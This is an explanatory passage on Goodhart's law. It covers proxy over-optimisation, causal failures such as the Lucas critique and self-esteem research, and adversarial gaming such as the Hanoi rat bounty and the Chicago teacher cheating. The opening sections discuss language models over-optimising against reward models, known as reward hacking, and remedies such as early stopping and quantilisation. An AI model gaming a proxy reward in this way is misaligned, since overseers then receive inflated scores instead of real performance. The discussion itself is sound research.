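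Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall against correct answers rather than relying on a stand-in judge. As they increased n to 512, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3 per cent and then dropped to 71.5 per cent. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, its accuracy fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

It is still difficult to predict when gains will turn into losses. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) can forecast how much very light optimisation will help and can detect the gains starting to level off. They stress that early levelling off does not imply an eventual fall, and they make no forecast outside the narrow range they checked. Ordinary accuracy tests of reward models can also mislead. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era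 of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring an answer do better on these tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model optimises against them.

### Optimising less, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to stop early, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to do so. The user first sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's. At each step, the user divides the increase in the proxy by the total distance moved, counting all changes, not only those in the proxy. The user stops when this ratio falls below sin θ times its largest possible value.

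In the gym example, the ratio is 1 while the idle hours last. It drops to 0.71 at the boundary, because each extra hour at the gym now also changes the time with friends. If the person sets θ at the true angle of 63 degrees, sin θ is 0.89 and they stop at 10 hours, exactly at the peak. If they wrongly believe that the angle is at most 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64 and they continue past the peak. Caution would leave them worse off if an hour with friends were worth only half a point, because stopping at 10 hours would give them a wellbeing of 15, while continuing would give them 20.

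In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. Someone who can occasionally observe the goal can use a less pessimistic rule. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, find the stopping point by comparing proxy scores with true scores on a sample of answers.

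Another remedy is to stay close to known cases. The farmer who never uses more than 4 bags is safe, but gains only 36 sacks of a possible 100. The person who keeps to 4 hours at the gym has a wellbeing of 24 instead of 30. In machine learning, the usual method is to subtract a penalty from the score based on the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the goal was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

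Yu and colleagues consider limits on the whole distribution of answers too conservative, because they also exclude unusual good answers. They instead penalise each answer according to how untypical it looks. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On the reasoning tasks it raised accuracy from 1.7 to 11.0 per cent, but using the reward model still lowered accuracy there, since picking the most typical answer without it achieved 22.1 per cent.

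More data extends the range of known cases, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the OpenAI design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, ten times as much data raises the useful amount of pressure by at most 2.3 nats.

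A third approach is to choose at random among good options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this and called it quantilisation. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that maximises its winnings on the stock market and may crash the market by accident, because its goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantiliser starts with a range of options that are mostly safe, such as things people ordinarily do, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Any one option is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be if the choice were completely random.

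*Embedded Agency* illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Suppose there are 10,000 apples. A buyer who picks at random from the shiniest 100 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of getting the rotten one, even if the rot makes it the shiniest of all. In that case, a buyer who always took the shiniest apple would be certain to get it.

The buyer usually gives up the best apple, and is protected only against failures that are rare to begin with. Suppose the person in the gym example considers every schedule from 0 to 20 hours, keeping 10 hours for friends whenever there is time, and picks at random from the top tenth. They would spend 18 to 20 hours at the gym and have an average wellbeing of 21, which is worse than the average of 25 from picking any schedule at random. Choosing only from the 1 to 4 hours they have already tried would give nearly 24, which is safe but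 well short of 30. Repetition also weakens the protection. With q at one tenth, a single choice can make a bad option ten times as likely, but six choices in a row can make a bad combination up to a million times as likely.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report on the risks of advanced AI, rejects limits on the amount of optimisation as not worth the loss of performance across the board. This objection is reasonable when failures do little harm, or when somebody can detect and reverse them. It is much weaker when the first clear sign of too much optimisation is a death, because giving up even 44 per cent of the possible gain may then be worthwhile.

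## Causal Goodhart: changing the measure without changing the goal

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, people change a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. The needle and the weather move together because both depend on air pressure, which pushing the needle doesn't change. People make the same mistake with other measures, where it is harder to see.

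A measure that is correlated with a goal can therefore help predict it even when changing the measure has no effect on the goal. Statisticians write E[G | M = 4] for the average goal among cases found with an M of 4, and E[G | do(M = 4)] for the average goal after somebody has set M to 4. Suppose M and G both depend on a hidden factor X, so that M = X + e₁ and G = X + e₂, where X and the two errors are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Among cases found with an M of 4, G averages 2, by the same arithmetic as for the employer's test. If somebody sets M to 4, G averages 0, because setting M doesn't change X or e₂.

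Now suppose M causes G directly, with G equal to half of M plus an error of the right size. Anyone who only watched M and G would see the same data as before, including the correlation of 0.5, but setting M to 4 would now raise G to 2. No one could tell these two situations apart by collecting more observations of M and G.

People usually avoid the crudest versions of this mistake. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, most examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, sound obnoxious. A more believable example is avoiding doctors because healthy people rarely get bad news from them.

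### Where the regulator steps in

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by the point at which the regulator intervenes. Two of them fit on one diagram, in which a child's understanding of fractions affects the answers in a homework book, and the answers determine the mark:

understanding → answers → mark

A child's mark is normally a fair guide to what the child understands. A teacher who alters the mark in the register changes the measure itself, which does nothing for the child's understanding and makes the mark useless as a guide to it. A parent who corrects the answers before the child hands them in changes an intermediate step. The mark then accurately records what is on the page, but the answers on the page no longer depend on what the child understands.

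The remaining case involves a shared cause. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a pair of tests on which pupils' scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests:

score on test A ← test-taking skill → score on test B

Let skill be X in the earlier equations, test A the measure and test B the goal. At first, pupils who score 4 on test A average 2 on test B, and pupils who score 0 on test A average 0 on test B. A teacher then drills the whole class until everybody's skill is 2. The average on both tests rises from 0 to 2. But pupils now average 2 on test B whatever they scored on test A, so the teacher can no longer use test A to find the pupils who need help with test B.

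This counts as a failure under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition even though the goal has improved, because the definition concerns the relationship between measure and goal. They say that the outcome need not be worse than before. The harm comes if the teacher keeps relying on test A. The farmer's barometer also involves a shared cause, but the farmer moves the needle without changing the air pressure, so that mistake is the same kind as altering the marks.

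This can happen even to a well-informed regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If the model leads the planner to put enough windmills in one place, they will slow the wind there and make the model incorrect.

### Choosing cases instead of changing them

A causal failure requires an intervention, so Garrabrant tests for one by imagining that we pick cases where the measure is already high instead of pushing it up. If the problem goes away, it was causal. For instance, someone who wants tall friends can sensibly look for them on basketball courts. Likewise, a programmer who picks the algorithm that did best on some sample problems doesn't risk a causal failure, since picking an algorithm doesn't change how it performs. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorems about increasingly strong selection can't cover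 causal failures either, because they model optimisation as keeping only the cases above a cut-off.

The test only works on cases that nobody has interfered with. After the drilling, picking pupils by their scores on test A no longer finds those who will do well on test B. A mistaken idea of what causes what can also make selection fail when nobody has interfered. If a school selects within a group of pupils who all have the same test-taking skill, scores on test A won't help, however strong the correlation was across the whole school. Manheim and Garrabrant class that as closer to an extremal failure.

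### The Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages from 1861 to 1957 tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists drew similar curves for prices, and many took them to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that a permanent change in inflation would not alter average unemployment. Economists tested this objection by running simulations on the main statistical models of the economy, and the results from every model contradicted it.

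In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such simulations could not settle the matter, however well the models forecast. His version of the trade-off is between inflation and output. Output stands in for employment because firms that produce more usually need more workers.

Picture a baker who sees the price of bread go up. If people want more bread, it pays to bake more. If all prices are rising, including those of flour and labour, it doesn't. The baker can't see the general price level straight away and has to guess how much of the surprise is special to bread. The best guess is a fraction θ, where

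θ = Var(relative prices) / (Var(relative prices) + Var(general price level))

and the variance of the general price level is measured around what people expected. This is the formula by which the employer split a test score into ability and luck. If the baker increases output by β per cent for each 1 per cent rise that seems special to bread, and everyone else behaves in the same way, the relative changes cancel out across the economy and leave

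output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose θ is one half, β is 1, and inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, so everybody expects 2 per cent.

| Actual inflation | Output against trend when people expect 2% | Output against trend when people expect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −2% |
| 4% | +1% | −1% |
| 6% | +2% | 0 |

An economist studying those years would see only the middle column, in which each extra point of inflation goes with half a per cent more output. That relationship is real and forecasts well. The government then uses it by aiming for 6 per cent inflation permanently. Output runs 2 per cent above trend while people still expect 2 per cent inflation, but returns to trend once they expect 6. By then, going back to 4 per cent inflation, which used to accompany good years, means a year of output below trend.

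Policy can also change the slope. If the government triples the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level, θ falls from one half to one quarter. The baker now attributes most price rises to inflation and responds half as much to each one.

Economists had tried to allow for slow adjustment by adding up the effects of current and past inflation. Lucas shows that this method can fail too. If 60 per cent of each year's inflation tends to carry over into the next, the sum in this example is 0.2. Each point of inflation then seems to raise output permanently by 0.2 per cent, when the true permanent effect is zero.

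Forecasters could tolerate these problems because they re-estimated their equations often and corrected them after a run of errors. This kept next quarter's forecast accurate but did not show what a new policy would do. The Bank of England's equations for M3 had the same weakness in 1971.

The errors can be large. Lucas also considered a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Economists had estimated its effect as if companies expected it to be permanent, but a company that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas put the effect on investment at about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this figure somewhat.

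The historical evidence on the Phillips curve is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual figures going back to 1857 for Britain and 1892 for the United States. They found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke up in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the US Federal Reserve's sharp turn against inflation in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift.

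Perhaps bond traders believed the Federal Reserve sooner than employers and unions did. Lucas allowed for such slow learning and concluded that governments can predict how people will respond to a rule only if they have announced it and people understand it. But if any delay can count as slow learning, the theory becomes hard to refute. The logic of the critique is sound, but economists have to measure the size and speed of the shift in each case.

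### Self-esteem and school grades

In 1986 the governor of California agreed to fund a task force on self-esteem at $245,000 a year. John Vasconcellos, the state politician behind it, hoped that raising self-esteem would reduce crime, teenage pregnancy and failure at school. He even hoped it would help to balance the state budget, since people with high self-esteem earn more and so pay more tax.

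Self-esteem correlated modestly with school results. *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* (Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues, 2003) cites an analysis by Hansford and Hattie of 128 studies with over 200,000 participants. The average correlation was between .21 and .26, so differences in self-esteem were associated with 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The correlation might exist because self-esteem improves grades, because good grades improve self-esteem, or because something else, such as a comfortable home, improves both.

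To find out which, Baumeister and colleagues looked at studies that followed the same pupils over time. Bachman and O'Malley tracked more than 1,600 young men for eight years from 1966. Family background, ability and early school results explained the correlation, and self-esteem at school had no significant direct link to how far the men later went in education. Rosenberg, Schooler and Schoenbach, using data on nearly 1,900 boys from the same project, estimated the effect of grades on self-esteem at .15 and the effect of self-esteem on grades at .08, which they could not distinguish from zero.

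Baumeister and colleagues concluded that high self-esteem partly results from doing well at school, and that nobody had shown that boosting it improves grades. They did find that people with high self-esteem are happier and persist longer after failure. According to Baumeister and Vohs (2018), all four authors changed their views while writing the review.

Few people had run a proper experiment, partly because withholding efforts to raise self-esteem from a control group seemed cruel. Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues (2007) ran one in *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*, and expected raising self-esteem to work. They recruited 90 students who had got a C, D or F in the first exam of a large psychology course, and emailed each of them a review question every week for six weeks. A randomly chosen third got only the question. Another third also got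 messages urging them to take responsibility for their grades. The rest were also told that students with high self-esteem get better grades, and that they should hold their heads high.

The scores of D and F students who got the self-esteem messages fell from 57 per cent in the first exam to 38 per cent in the final. The scores of D and F students in the other two groups did not change significantly. C students' scores fell slightly whichever emails they got. Forsyth and colleagues suggest that the messages may have encouraged weak students to think well of themselves whatever their results, and that some may then have put in less effort.

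This evidence is striking but thin. Each group had only about 15 D and F students, and the key result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also isn't clear that the emails raised self-esteem. Students who got them rated themselves at 4.3 out of 5, against 3.9 for those who got only the question, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The 2003 review relied on an early account of what appears to be the same experiment, so the review and the experiment should not count as separate evidence of harm.

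Orth and Robins (2022), in *Is High Self-Esteem Beneficial?*, challenge the review's conclusion. They rely on a later analysis of 60 studies and 49,000 people, in which self-esteem predicted later achievement with a coefficient of .08. If two pupils have the same earlier results but one has self-esteem a standard deviation higher, that pupil later does 0.08 standard deviations better on average. Rosenberg and colleagues had found the same figure, so the new evidence mostly makes a small estimate more precise. Orth and Robins argue that effects of this size are normal in psychology and can add up over the years. They also cite intervention studies in which performance improved, but grant that the programmes may have changed other things, such as optimism.

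In reply, Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs (2022) caution in *Feeling good without doing good* that when success is measured objectively, the effects depend on the outcome and the area of life.

A coefficient of .08 may not reflect any causal effect. If two pupils both score 60 on a test and confidence partly reflects ability, the more confident pupil is probably more able and had a bad day. That pupil will tend to do better next time even if confidence itself does nothing. Sorjonen and Melin (2024), in *Spurious prospective effects between general and domain-specific self-esteem*, reanalysed 38 studies of how general self-esteem and confidence in particular areas affect each other over time, and concluded that this kind of regression to the mean accounted for all the apparent effects.

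The same arithmetic applies to school results, though they did not examine them. Suppose self-esteem has a correlation of .25 with each of two tests, and the tests have a correlation of .7 with each other because both are imperfect measures of the same fixed ability. The coefficient is then .08 even with no causal effect. Orth and Robins can fairly answer that many recent studies correct for measurement error, background and intelligence.

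Narrower beliefs may be a better target. Yeager (2011) describes randomised experiments in which brief exercises aimed at pupils' thoughts and feelings about school had large effects on achievement, sometimes lasting for years. Later estimates of the average effect are smaller, and Orth and Robins quote one of 0.08 standard deviations for exercises that teach pupils that ability can grow.

### Trying it out first

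Garrabrant's remedy is to check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. The most direct check is to raise the measure for some people chosen at random and see whether the goal rises too. In the example with the hidden factor X, this trial would show no effect, although the correlation suggested a gain of 2. The same check can show that a drug improves a laboratory value without helping patients live longer.

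A trial tests a particular way of raising the measure. The emails to struggling students may have changed their sense of control as well as their self-esteem, which makes it harder for a psychologist to isolate the effect of self-esteem. This matters much less to a college that only wants to know whether to send the emails.

Averages can also hide a proxy's failures. Online companies routinely test changes on random groups of users and judge the results by a quick measure, such as clicks, because satisfaction or loyalty takes months to show. But clickbait raises clicks while lowering satisfaction. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a way to score quick measures that includes looking for groups of users in which a measure moves opposite to the slow outcome, even though it tracks that outcome well overall.

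Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, doubts that the remedy goes far enough. He argues that even randomised trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they cover every combination of the relevant factors. Ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give over a million. He also says that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method stays fast as the number of variables grows. When a reader asked in what sense this was true, Manheim pointed to a paper and said he might be wrong, since computational complexity is not his field.

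This is too strong as an argument against trials, because a regulator seldom needs to know the whole causal structure. A randomised trial can estimate how one action affects one goal without it. But the estimate holds for the conditions of the trial, and using the result widely may change those conditions. Manheim gives the example of killing birds because they eat crops. The birds also eat insects that do more damage, as China found after its campaign against sparrows in the late 1950s. A trial on a single farm might well have looked like a success, because birds from neighbouring farms would have kept eating the insects.

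The same difficulty arises over time. A government that tested the Phillips curve with one year of unexpected inflation would have seen output rise, as its equations implied. The gain would have been real, but it would have disappeared once people came to expect the higher rate.

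## Adversarial Goodhart: people act to satisfy the measure

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, people care about the figure itself because somebody uses it to make a decision that affects them. They then raise it in ways that don't serve the goal. The baker who learned to expect inflation, by contrast, had no interest in the government's statistics.

The social scientist Donald Campbell described this in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. American police who needed a higher rate could offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed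 that many confessed to burglaries they hadn't committed. The false confessions made the clearance rate a worse guide to police work. They also made the courts less just, because the burglars who confessed to the most crimes could get the lightest sentences.

Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. The vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anything political had depended on the census.

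### Where the motive comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures into two cases. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has different goals from the regulator and exploits a measure the regulator was going to use anyway. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward or penalty to the measure, as the Bank of England did with the corset. Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law to misalignment, but Campbell's police were under pressure to raise the clearance rate, which looks more like a cobra effect.

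A hiring example illustrates their model of misalignment. An employer hires everyone who scores at least 2 on a test, where the score is ability plus an error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error is a knack for tests that doesn't help at work. A recruitment agency supplies the applicants and wants its clients to get the jobs. It knows who has the knack, so it sends clients whose error is 1 or more and, to look impartial, an equal number of non-clients whose error is −1 or less.

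The two groups are equally able, but about 33 per cent of the clients pass, compared with about 0.04 per cent of the others. Almost everyone the employer hires is a client. The average ability of those hired is 1.00, whereas it would have been 1.32 with ordinary applicants.

Manheim and Garrabrant write X for the error in the regulator's measure, and the agent selects on a measure of its own:

agent's measure = agent's goal × X

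If the agency's goal is +1 for a client and −1 for anyone else, this measure is high for clients who test well and for other people who test badly. As long as X averages zero, the measure is uncorrelated with the agency's goal before the employer selects anyone. Anyone who checked the agency's list would find as many outsiders as clients and no difference in ability. The favouritism appears only once the employer applies the cut-off.

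In a cobra effect, the agent adds the regulator's measure to its existing goal. Usually the agent then changes some cause of the measure that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. But an agent can also improve the measure just by choosing which cases to take. Some employment offices rated their staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. A hospital can similarly lower its death rate by avoiding the sickest patients.

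### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in India

The best-documented bounty story is about rats in Hanoi. In the 1890s the French colonial government built modern sewers there, and brown rats arriving by ship and train moved into them. Plague was spreading from southern China, and researchers had recently traced it to rat fleas. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini, the historian Michael Vann says the sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so in April 1902 the city offered the public a few cents for each rat. Officials asked for only the tails because they didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, as Vann explains in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018).

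The daily count of tails rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once exceeded 20,000. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed. Villagers outside the city had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

The officials had assumed that every tail came from a dead rat, that the rat had lived in Hanoi, and that it would have existed without the bounty. Releasing the rats broke the first assumption, smuggling the second and farming the third. The threat of plague didn't prevent any of this. A villager who bred rats kept the whole bounty but shared any extra risk of plague with everyone else in the area.

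The evidence for the bounty is good. In a French archive, Vann found about a hundred forms recording the daily kill. The forms contain no explanation of the numbers, and Vann pieced together the rest of the story from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He doesn't estimate how many tails came from rat farms, so it isn't clear whether Hanoi ended up with more rats or the city merely wasted its money.

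The cobra effect, a term the German economist Horst Siebert coined in 2001, takes its name from a better-known story with much weaker evidence. The British in Delhi supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and when the government cancelled the reward, they released the snakes. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) finds little evidence for the story, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it "supposed".

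The most detailed check is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, which draws on newspapers and government records. In 1872 the province of Madras began paying a bounty of two annas for every venomous snake, and the monthly count rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873 the government halved the bounty and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but doubted it because there were so many wild snakes to catch.

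Officials took the idea seriously anyway. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards because they would encourage breeding, though it cited no cases. When it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society ten years later, the secretary replied that breeding was "highly improbable" and that, to his knowledge, cobras had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour arose because people collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward on any venomous young. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who favoured bounties, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because the snakes took too long to grow, but this argument is weaker if hatchlings also earned the reward.

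Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and concluded that the story almost certainly never happened. The society is a conservation group that considers the story a racist fable, and its records come from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, with none from Delhi. Small-scale breeding could also have gone unrecorded. But nobody seems to have produced evidence of any breeding, so Hanoi is a much better example.

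### When a weaker incentive works better

People can satisfy a measure at the expense of the goal without deceiving anyone. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the tested basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that both can happen at once, and that the best bonus may then be small or zero.

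Suppose a teacher spends 10 hours a week on arithmetic drill, which the test measures, and 20 hours teaching pupils to write and argue, which it doesn't. Multiplying the two numbers gives the weekly value to the pupils in dollars, so an hour of either kind of teaching is worth more when there is more of the other. The school then pays an hourly bonus for drill. For every $7 an hour of bonus, the teacher does 8 more hours of drill a week, taking 4 from the other teaching and 4 from free time.

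| Bonus per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value to pupils | Value minus cost of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 20 | $200 | $200 |
| $7 | 18 | 16 | $288 | $260 |
| $14 | 26 | 12 | $312 | $200 |
| $21 | 34 | 8 | $272 | $20 |
| $28 | 42 | 4 | $168 | −$280 |

The last column subtracts what the change in workload costs the teacher, which averages half the bonus for each added hour of drill. It doesn't subtract the bonus, because that only moves money from the school to the teacher.

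Test scores would go up with every row of the table. The pupils do best at $14, but their gain over no bonus then only just offsets the teacher's extra effort. The best bonus overall is $7, and at $28 even the pupils are worse off than with no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the teacher doesn't mind an uncertain income, it reduces to

best bonus = value of another measured hour − s × value of another unmeasured hour

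where s is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained, here one half. At a bonus of $7, another hour of drill is worth $16 to the pupils and another hour of writing and argument is worth $18. The formula gives 16 − 9 = 7. A school that expected the other teaching to stay at 20 hours would value an hour of drill at $20 and offer that as the bonus. The net value would then fall to about $53.

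When measured work crowds out more of the teacher's other work, s is larger and the best bonus is smaller, which can make the bonus negative. If the two kinds of work make each other easier, s is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than the drill alone would justify. A noisy test lowers the best bonus for a teacher who dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to offer no bonus at all. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor doesn't mind how they divide their working hours between these things. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, will then lead them to put all their effort into finishing on time. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed price. This assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of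 work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom defend by arguing that people may enjoy working up to some limit.

They also suggest ways to keep a strong incentive. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, who gets a bonus, and the other tasks to a second worker, who gets a fixed wage. Or the agent can own the part of the business's value that nobody can measure. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, so a strong incentive to sell does less harm. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

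### Cheating in Chicago's schools

Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had tampered with the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that Chicago's public schools gave every year. They had each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000, and over 700,000 yearly records for pupils in third to seventh grade.

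One sign of cheating is a large jump in a class's scores that doesn't last, because the pupils haven't learned anything. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils next year)²

A class at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. A class with an excellent teacher might be at 0.95 and then 0.50, which scores only 1.15.

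They also looked for strange patterns of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers, so they searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. They checked how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

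An honest class can show odd answers or an odd jump in scores by chance, so the method depends on how often the two occur together. Across the three quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, those with odder answers were only slightly more likely to have an odd jump in scores. That likelihood rose steeply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many of those classes would have had odd jumps if the slight trend had continued, and attributed the excess to cheating.

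They estimated that between 1.1 and 2.1 per cent of classes cheated on any given test, depending on where they set the thresholds, and that between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent cheated on at least one of the four tests in a year. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. But when they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught the change only 4 per cent of the time. Their estimates also exclude teachers who filled in blanks at random at the end of the test, a practice that seemed to be common.

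Cheating increased with the incentive to cheat. After Chicago's schools came under new leadership in 1996, the tests began to matter much more, especially for weak pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. It was less common in mixed-grade classes, where two different exams made it harder, and in classes where it brought less benefit because more of the pupils' scores didn't count. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions high stakes elsewhere too, including states where entire school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of bad results.

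Cheating accounted for no more than 10 per cent of Chicago's gains, according to the Chicago Reporter's coverage of an early version of the study. The rest could be real learning, or practice at this particular kind of test.

A natural check is to give the same pupils another test of the same skills that their teachers cannot influence. In the 1980s, Chicago retested pupils at 23 schools under suspicion and 17 others, using a second version of the test under tighter control, and the suspect schools did much worse. Jacob and Levitt later arranged a similar retest for individual classes. The classes they suspected lost much of their score, while the others kept their gains.

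These retests can identify cheating, but they don't distinguish learning from teaching to the test. Pupils who had practised the exam's style of question would probably do well both times. Detecting the effect of that practice would take a different kind of test that nobody had prepared for.

The line between teaching to a test and cheating can be unclear. In an earlier experiment in Texarkana, schools paid private contractors according to how much pupils' scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that raising that score was the agreed goal.

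### Making a measure harder to game

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) collects remedies for problems like these. Manheim supports them with reasoning and examples, but no experiments comparing them, and acknowledges ways they can fail.

A regulator can add measures so that less of the work goes unmeasured. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, the school has a reason to cut art, and even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the subject some protection. In the multitask example, any usable measure of writing and argument would let the school reward time spent on them. But more measures don't help if people can game them all in the same way. A teacher who alters answer sheets in arithmetic can alter them in reading too, and many of the Chicago classes that cheated did so on more than one test. Each new measure also needs its own safeguards,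 and more tests leave less time for lessons.

Secrecy works well for exam questions, because pupils can know what they are supposed to learn without knowing the questions. But people gradually work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so Manheim recommends using one once and then replacing it. Secrecy also fails if the people who know the secret gain from good results. Chicago's exams had both problems. The exam papers reached schools a week or two before the test, some teachers kept copies, and the city used only three versions between 1993 and 2000.

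The regulator can also decide by lottery which measures will count. Suppose gaming one measure costs $30 and brings in $100 if that measure counts. If the measure has a one in four chance of counting, the expected return is $25 and gaming is no longer profitable. Someone who can game it for $20 will still do so, and honest work on that measure also earns only a quarter as much on average. For people who care only about their average reward, the lottery has the same effect as openly giving each of four measures a quarter of the weight. But the lottery leaves the regulator less to measure, and it leads people who dislike risk to spread their efforts. Manheim warns that people may find the lottery unfair.

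A regulator can also choose the measure after people have acted and ignore any part of the results that shows signs of gaming. This gives the regulator a freedom much like the one researchers abuse in p-hacking, when they try several analyses and report the one that worked. The regulator could use it to reward friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim proposes announcing a list of measures in advance, then letting an outsider drop or reweight measures but change nothing else.

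Jacob and Levitt's method could serve as a later audit of this kind, but a teacher who knew how it worked could often avoid detection. In one set of simulations, Jacob and Levitt changed scattered answers instead of a consecutive block. The method then caught 2 per cent of the mildest cheating and 34 per cent of moderate cheating, compared with 4 per cent and a little under 60 per cent for blocks. It still caught almost all of the most extreme cases, so an audit like this may limit how much teachers cheat even when it can't stop them from cheating.

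Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it, so that a salesperson who has met the target has less reason to pester customers. This relieves the pressure on people comfortably above the standard but concentrates it on those just below. Jacob and Levitt warn that incentives with a sharp cut-off are especially likely to lead to cheating.

Before choosing any of these, a regulator can look for ways to game the measure, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. An hour of this in Hanoi might have led officials to require whole rats, which would have stopped people from releasing rats without tails but not from farming or smuggling them. If no version of the measure withstands this test, Manheim would either keep it for feedback, such as finding out which teachers need help, or abandon it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage follows from the same reasoning.

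### Objections to the four categories

The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. In one of its examples, people pay 10 per cent tax if their income is at or below a threshold, and 15 per cent on their whole income if it is higher. If the threshold is $50,000, someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but someone who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350. People near the threshold will sensibly turn down such a raise. Executives who inflate their company's earnings to get a bonus are also responding to an incentive, but they are lying, and the two problems need different solutions.

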